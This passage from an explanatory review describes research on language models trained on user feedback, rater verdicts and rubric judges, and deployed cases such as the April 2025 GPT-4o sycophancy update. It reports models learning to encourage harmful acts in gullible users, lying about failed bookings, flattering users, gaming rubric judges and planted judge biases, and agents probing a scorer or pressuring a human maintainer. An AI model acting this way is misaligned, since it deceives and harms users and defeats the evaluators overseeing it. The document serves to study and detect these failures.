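Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as the thumbs-up button in a chat window. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. (Micah Carroll is also an author of the reanalysis.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

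1. The model talks with simulated users, whose situations another language model has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

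The researchers built four environments in which they expected trouble.

| Environment | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful desire, such as to drink or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request to book something, with a booking tool that always fails | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
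| Political questions | A political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Other models developed similar behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters.

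In these first experiments, harmful replies could win positive feedback from every user. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they reduced the share of users who would reward harmful replies to as little as 2 percent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

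It could do this because it received a short description of each user, and those of users who could be gamed implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up where half of the users could be gamed and the only sign was a favourite colour, the model still learned to encourage people who liked red. In another, the two groups began with identical descriptions and messages, so the model could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who could be gamed and 20 percent of those with the others.

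Standard tests would probably miss a model like this. When 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the model scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

Williams and colleagues also had a second evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation, and they discarded those it judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini caught the lies but tended to miss the discouragement. A developer who had a second physician veto the insomnia assistant's worst transcripts could have the same problem,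 because the remaining replies would be those that please the first physician and that the second doesn't recognize as harmful.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its reply. Still, the result suggests that asking a system to explain its advice is a poor way to check whether it has an objective target, since this model was rewarded for users' approval but explained its advice as though it had been rewarded for doing them good.

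Williams and colleagues call these behaviors feedback gaming rather than feedback tampering, because the model exploits weaknesses users already have and doesn't change the users in a deep or lasting way. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. These experiments support the earlier point that exploitation doesn't require a long horizon, but they don't test whether a policy would learn to change its evaluators.

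The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and decided what would please them. In the action advice setting, for example, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which made their later feedback more positive. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it would. The results wouldn't apply if real users never rewarded harmful replies, but it is easy to believe that at least a few do.

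### From users to paid raters

Like the simulated users, the physician sees only part of what the system did. If the assistant claimed to have sent a referral to a sleep clinic, she might believe it, just as they believed their bookings had been made. She might not find out that the claim was false, whereas a real user would learn at the airport that there was no ticket.

Unlike a user who hopes to keep gambling, the rater has no personal reason to reward a reply that approves of it. This should protect her from the most obvious attempts to tell the user what they want to hear, but a confident argument or an invented statistic could still mislead her.

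Another important difference, Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can't give its worst replies only to the few annotators who would approve of them, so it has to produce replies that work on average across all annotators.

Suppose an over-reassuring reply raises the rating by 4 points with 2 percent of raters and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else. A policy that can identify the 2 percent gives the reply only to them and gains an average of 0.08 points per conversation. A policy that can't identify them has to give the reply to everyone or no one. Giving it to everyone would lose an average of 0.90 points per conversation, and would gain points only if more than a fifth of raters liked the reply. Keeping raters anonymous therefore removes the reward for exploiting rare weaknesses, but not weaknesses that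 most raters share.

The protection also depends on the model having no information about its raters. Williams and colleagues mention an exception where annotators chat with the model and then rate its replies. What they write can reveal who they are, much as the conversations did for simulated users with identical descriptions. The subject of a conversation might also reveal something about the rater, if a developer always sends questions about sleep to the same few physicians.

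Developers have still used user feedback because it is free and plentiful. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a message a "Love" reaction. Across ten past policy updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. But the paper warns that the model mainly captures positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Even very accurate predictions of users' reactions can therefore be a poor measure of whether users benefited.

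### Experiments since 2025

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48 percent increase. All four kinds also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. These results fit the original findings of Wen and colleagues and cover a wider range of faults than wrong answers. But more frequent weasel words don't show that people came to believe more false things, which the false positive rate was meant to measure.

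In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A reward model can learn errors that have a consistent direction, and a policy can then exploit them, but the researchers didn't train a policy to see whether it would.

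Wu, whose participants rarely noticed when someone had swapped their preferences, also tested how corrupted labels affect training. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal fell by half, which suggests that reward models tolerate a fair number of bad labels. The usual accuracy measure hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it might not notice the damage. With half of the labels corrupted, choosing the replies with the highest reward was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as the selection became stricter. However, the corruption was deliberate and didn't come from a policy that had learned to mislead raters.

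None of these experiments establishes how much ordinary training on paid raters' verdicts teaches a model to mislead them. A better test would give the policy and its evaluators the information they need, train on real raters' verdicts, and then have other people judge the results against an answer key. The repaired reading experiment already provides much of this. Its trained policy still answers wrongly 28 percent of the time, and people could judge whether training has made its arguments for those answers more convincing.

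## Experiments that train language models on expert-written rubrics

When a physician rates a finished reply, the assistant's tone or an invented statistic can sway her rating. If she writes a rubric before seeing the reply, the assistant can't persuade her to lower her standard. Expert-written rubrics are probably the closest current practice comes to an objective standard of benefit. But during training, a model judge usually decides whether each reply meets the criteria, and the assistant's wording can still influence that decision.

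### HealthBench and its judge

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this approach to medical conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, across seven themes such as emergency referrals and global health (The National Law Review, *HealthBench*). The project involved 262 physicians from 60 countries (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

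In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to grade the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, a response gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the response meets. The score is the sum of those criteria's points divided by the maximum possible.

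OpenAI checked this judge on responses that physicians had also graded, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000. Both checks measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In the repeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, close to OpenAI's original 0.709. The physicians scored lower against one another, at 0.681.

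That doesn't make GPT-4.1 a better judge than a physician. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on about 22.5 percent of cases, which limits how well any judge can match them. Their agreement also varied by theme, from 0.57 to 0.73. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reports a less favourable result for its model judges. On 52 of the original cases, they scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

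OpenAI's check also covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85 percent of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, so the check provides little evidence about them. It also doesn't show how well the judge would grade responses from a policy trained to satisfy it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward is usually a weighted sum of scores on individual criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that methods using a separate rubric for each request depend on the reliability of both the rubric's source and the evaluator who applies it.

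Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that always lies between 0 and 1. A reply earns points for each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and the total is then divided by all the points at stake:

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over criteria with wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over criteria with wₖ < 0)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that it describes the reply and 0 otherwise.

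The insomnia rubric from earlier gives 2 points for asking about snoring and current medication and 3 for recommending a fixed wake-up time, and it deducts 10 for suggesting alcohol. Of the 15 points at stake, 5 are positive.

| The reply | Reward R | HealthBench's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy and gives no advice | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Recommends the fixed rising time but asks nothing | 13/15 = 0.87 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
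| Recommends it, asks both questions and suggests a glass of wine | 5/15 = 0.33 | −5/5 = −1 |
| Recommends it, asks both questions and doesn't mention alcohol | 15/15 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |

The formulas give different numbers but rank the replies in the same order. A reply that offers only sympathy earns as much as 0.67, but this does no harm in the training method that Mahmoud and colleagues use. The policy writes 16 replies to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The differences between scores therefore matter, such as the 0.2 that a reply gains by recommending a fixed rising time.

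### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

To find out how much of the reward a policy gains in this way is real, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

Language models, not physicians, wrote the rubrics for this training. The rubrics came from a collection that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *RubricHub*. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted criteria, which were then merged. The results therefore concern detailed model-written rubrics and may not carry over completely to rubrics written by experts.

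Mahmoud and colleagues checked the training judge by having a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same responses. They chose models from three developers to depend less on any one evaluator. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both domains.

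They then compared checkpoints, saved versions of the policy, 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge says that the current response meets it and said that the previous checkpoint's response didn't. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

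Suppose the judge newly credits the insomnia assistant with asking both questions, worth 2 points, and recommending a fixed time to get up, worth 3. If the whole panel finds that the assistant never asked about snoring, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

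By the end of training under the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent new gains in medicine were therefore false. The rate started at about 39 percent and rose by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to a small model.

The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more frequent, or because genuine improvements become rarer while the number of false credits stays the same. But the rewards show that the policy stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

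Results were similar on HealthBench, which used physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell back to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Training with the weak judge still helped, so a developer might have done fairly well by stopping early, but the weak judge's own score never indicated when to stop.

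Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that closely tracked the panel's score and didn't require the panel's ratings. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write responses, and compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned to write such responses without the rubric, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

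In the same test, the original model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score that any policy trained with the weak judge achieved without it. Some of this gap must come from facts that the rubrics give away. But the gap also suggests that the model could already write much of what the rubrics rewarded, and that it lacked, in part, knowledge of what their writers would ask for.

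### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. The panel members' macro-F1 was between 0.79 and 0.81, while the weak judge scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The graded responses came from older models and the rubrics were different, so the check shows that the panel is generally competent at grading, but not that it grades this policy's responses correctly.

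The strong judge scored 0.80 in both domains, level with the panel. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong judge gave, it is unclear which is right, and some of the remaining 15 to 21 percent may be the panel's error. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if all three panel members reject it. That reasoning works if the members make different mistakes. But they agree with one another on at least 95 percent of criteria, much more closely than they agree with human experts, which suggests that they share many mistakes.

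The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, since the judge did worse when measured against both human experts and the panel, and the HealthBench scores also fell.

### Three ways a judge gives false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The insomnia rubric can illustrate these groups.

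- **Partly met criteria (36 percent).** The rubric rewards asking about snoring and current medication. The assistant asks only about medication, and the judge gives full credit.
- **Unstated content (35 percent).** A criterion requires a warning that the first weeks will be tiring. The assistant only encourages the person to keep going, and the judge infers the warning.
- **Imprecise matches (29 percent).** The rubric requires a fixed rising time. The assistant recommends "a regular routine", and the judge accepts this as the same thing.

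The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more responses that nearly met the criteria, and the judge kept accepting them. The policy doesn't seem to have discovered a special trick. These responses differ from the persuasive arguments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but the patient who isn't told that the first weeks are tiring might be no better off.

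### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Suppose the assistant asks both questions, recommends a fixed rising time, avoids recommending alcohol, and then adds twenty more tips, including one to take long naps. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give this reply full marks because the rubric doesn't mention naps, even though long naps would undermine the treatment.

A better judge makes fewer errors in applying the rubric, but it can't make up for criteria the rubric leaves out. The exploitation rate can't detect these omissions, because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained on the strong judge's scores, once with the rubric and once without it. Neither comparison was a tie on 432 of the 500 questions. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained policy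 when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it.

The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

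The trained policy's responses were almost three times as long, which probably explains much of this. The researchers classified 90 percent of the rubrics' weight as rewarding a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent as rewarding it for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Training raised the share of criteria met from 28 to 43 percent for including content, but lowered it from 52 to 50 percent for avoiding faults. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain of any category, from 26 to 60 percent.

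The imbalance is understandable, because a physician can list the main things a good reply about insomnia should include but not everything that could be wrong with one. Li and colleagues' method for building RubricHub may have made the imbalance worse. After drafting a rubric, the method examines two of the best available responses and turns whatever makes them exceptional into further criteria. Medical rubrics in the collection average more than 30 criteria, so training on them encourages long responses.

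However, the judges without a rubric still had instructions, so they too were comparing the responses by a written standard. The instructions asked them to rate conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard penalized the same fault the researchers suspected. Most physicians would probably endorse it, but none compared these responses, and nobody knows which ones would have helped patients more.

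Factual correctness apparently fell mainly because the policy wrote longer responses. Longer responses contained more incorrect claims, but meeting more of the criteria that reward content had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The extra errors could still harm a patient, who might act on any one of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5 percent of the weight concerns avoiding faults, and found a weaker effect. The panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it on 33 percent of the questions without ties, down from 70 percent. The overall rating given without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers see the weaker effect as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. That balance may explain why its rubrics favoured the trained policy less often,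 but it can't explain why the rating given without them fell less. The policy was also still the one trained on RubricHub, so the comparison doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would have done.

High scores on physicians' rubrics can also be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.3 on HealthBench after training on RubricHub, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. The model may give better medical advice than GPT-5, or it may have learned to write the kind of thorough answer that scores well on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, the version trained on science rubrics scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks cover different subjects.

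If a judge misapplies the insomnia rubric, the assistant's effective target depends on what the judge believes about its replies. A rubric that omits naps makes the target depend on what the physician thought of when she wrote it. Researchers have begun to address these faults separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair rubrics before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training to make the reward harder to exploit.

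### Planting a bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that the judges already made, so they had to work out afterwards what the policy had exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced the errors deliberately. In their set-up, CHERRL, one model judge scores a response against the rubric. A second checks only for a particular feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers can track the rubric score separately.

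The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time: certain words or phrases, a warm closing tone, a particular format, and responses that praise themselves. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, on either HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, or VerInstruct, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions.

The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step when the total reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the preferred feature had become common in high-scoring responses. On HealthBench, the policy exploited three of the four preferences but never the one for a format.

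| Planted preference | Early link with good responses (odds ratio) | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Warm closing tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Set phrases, such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means that it was equally common in both. The policy found a preference sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good responses, presumably because training reinforced the two together. The herbal tea in the earlier example was similar, since the assistant happened to mention it in its more careful replies. The order was the same on VerInstruct, and it also held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus in some of the runs, but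 six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

A preference that takes a long time to find isn't necessarily less harmful. The policy took 460 steps to exploit the judge's preference for self-praise, yet its final score was well below the 42.8 it had before training. With the other two preferences, its score still improved slightly, but less than it would have with an unbiased judge. Physicians wrote all the rubrics in these runs, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

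The planted bonus was large and consistent, so policies might take longer to find an accidental bias, or it might never matter. The score that Wang and colleagues treat as clean also comes from a model judge, which may have its own biases. CHERRL is better evidence about how policies find a judge's biases than about how often they do so in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether another model could detect the exploitation from the training records, without access to the clean score or to what they had planted. An agent that compared responses across many steps found it in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from one step at a time, missed all three cases on HealthBench. An invitation to "feel free to ask" at the end of a medical reply looks harmless unless one sees that many high-scoring replies have started to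 end that way.

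## What deployed systems show

Wang and colleagues could tell when the policy exploited the judge's bias because they had planted it, but the developer of a public chatbot doesn't know its evaluators' biases in advance. OpenAI has published accounts of two relevant cases. In one, it trained ChatGPT partly on users' approval and had to withdraw the resulting model. In the other, mental health clinicians helped define good responses and later graded them.

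### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that it told someone who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

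Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it to include tailoring responses to human evaluators' quirks instead of improving the responses, so sycophancy in this sense exploits the evaluator.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

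For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply to the insomnia patient 0.3 points above a flattering one. A new signal scores the flattering reply 0.2 points higher, and another change to the training has the same effect. The frank reply still scores 0.1 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher with both. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen no problem. OpenAI has not said how much weight its signals had or what the primary one measures.

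The update then passed most of its tests. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, and they liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

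Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. These testers spend time with each new model before launch and compare its behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

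User approval drove the fault, and testers whose verdicts depended less on that approval partly caught it. This is encouraging for the idea of having experts judge what is good for users. But as far as OpenAI's accounts show, the update was not trained on these testers' impressions, so it was not selected for faults they would miss. If their impressions had been the reward, they might have liked the model as much as the users did.

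The testers' record is also mixed. The March version that OpenAI restored had presumably gone through a similar review, yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Many users were also good judges. They complained about the April version almost as soon as it became public, even though the smaller group in the A/B test had liked it.

OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block future launches even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but the assistant rewarded for Alice's future satisfaction still supported her eating fast food.

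### When users approve of harm

The April update was unusual enough for users to notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

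The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, the share was well below average. Users seem to rate a conversation lower when they recognize the harm, and someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't recognize it.

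These data don't show that the risky content caused the approval. Users chose which conversations to rate, they rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. Experiments can address some of these problems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The sycophantic responses made participants less inclined to repair such conflicts, but participants rated those responses as better and trusted the model more. The researchers detected the effect on willingness to repair conflicts only because they measured more than ratings.

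Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour the kind of responses that users preferred. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward model score. Choosing from more responses didn't much change how often the chosen one was risky. The reward model therefore didn't discourage risky responses, but it was better than raw user approval, which seemed to favour them. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the responses was inconsistent, so the true effect could be somewhat different.

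### Clinicians who define and grade good responses

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Among other things, they wrote ideal responses, analysed the models' responses and rated them for safety. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review its definitions.

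Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. OpenAI also had model judges compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version. It separately estimated how often responses in real use did not fully comply with the taxonomies.

| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Model judges: compliant responses, August to October | OpenAI's estimate for real use: fewer non-compliant responses |
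|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of verdicts. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and how much depends on the share of responses they marked as undesirable. If each clinician marked half of them, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each marked only a fifth, chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't give a chance-corrected figure.

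The evaluation was only partly separate from the training. OpenAI calls the graders independent, and their verdicts are a useful check on the model judges. But OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, and the same network of clinicians supplied both ideal responses and ratings. It doesn't say whether any individual did both. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the October update, since the August version of GPT-5 was already less inclined to validate users.

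The model judges' scores probably overstate the improvement for another reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that existing models handled badly. A new model would probably do better on such cases even if it made as many mistakes elsewhere. On two older self-harm tests, scores rose only from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890, compared with a rise from 0.273 to 0.926 on the new mental health test. However, OpenAI had been working on self-harm for longer, so there may also have been less to fix.

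People outside OpenAI found improvements too. In October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* was less favourable, concluding that the model was still far from safe for people in crisis. ChatGPT seems to have moved towards what clinicians want, though it is hard to say how far.

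Whether it moved towards what helps users is less certain. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The updated model thanks them and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things. Most clinicians would probably approve, but the transcript doesn't show whether the user then called a friend or felt rebuffed. OpenAI staff told the newsletter Platformer that they still had a lot of work to do with experts to understand the "ideal path forward".

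Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. These complaints count against the model if the target is user satisfaction, but under an objective standard of benefit they might mean that the model had stopped feeding an unhealthy attachment, or that lonely people had lost something that helped them. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Clinicians may help set a standard of benefit, but the developer decides how much weight to give it relative to users' approval.

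### Follow-ups in 2026

OpenAI has since extended the work to risks that emerge slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next. Clinicians advised on when the system should write these notes and how long it should use them. In internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. These tests counted how often the model gave the response OpenAI intended. The post does not report clinicians' ratings of the responses or a rate of agreement.

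OpenAI has a larger project on health advice in general. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and OpenAI had turned their feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own responses to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher than the physicians' responses, including for accuracy and completeness.

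This is a better check than having the people who wrote the rubrics grade the model, and the higher accuracy rating is reassuring after the decline Mahmoud and colleagues found in their policy. But OpenAI says only that the panel was separate from the physicians who wrote the responses. It doesn't say whether panel members had also helped shape the model. OpenAI had also spent years learning what physicians look for in a response, while the physicians who competed with the model just answered the questions.

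### Agents that study or pressure an evaluator

In two incidents in 2026, AI systems tried to learn about an evaluator or influence one. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that agents in a cyber evaluation were mainly trying to understand how its scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Incident Report* that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a human software maintainer, who refused its code.

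Both incidents are relevant to the formal models of influence, because they suggest that current agents sometimes treat a judge as part of the problem to solve. But neither shows a system changing what a rater considers beneficial. The scorer was an automatic program that checked whether agents had completed a task, so it had no view of what is beneficial. The maintainer was a person, but was deciding whether to accept some code, and that decision wasn't a training reward. The refusal also suggests that the maintainer's standard didn't change. AISI adds that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

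### What better ratings leave open

Suppose clinicians mark 40 of 100 older responses as undesirable and only 22 of 100 new ones. The new responses may help people more, or they may just contain more of what clinicians look for, such as a referral or a careful tone, without helping. Or months of reading ChatGPT's responses may have made its current style seem normal to the clinicians, so they judge older responses more harshly. Clinicians who had never worked with OpenAI could help test this last possibility, but they couldn't detect a mistake that the whole profession shares.

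To do that, someone would have to find out what happened to the people who received the advice. A few studies have measured such outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being. None of these studies compared a model before and after clinicians helped change it.

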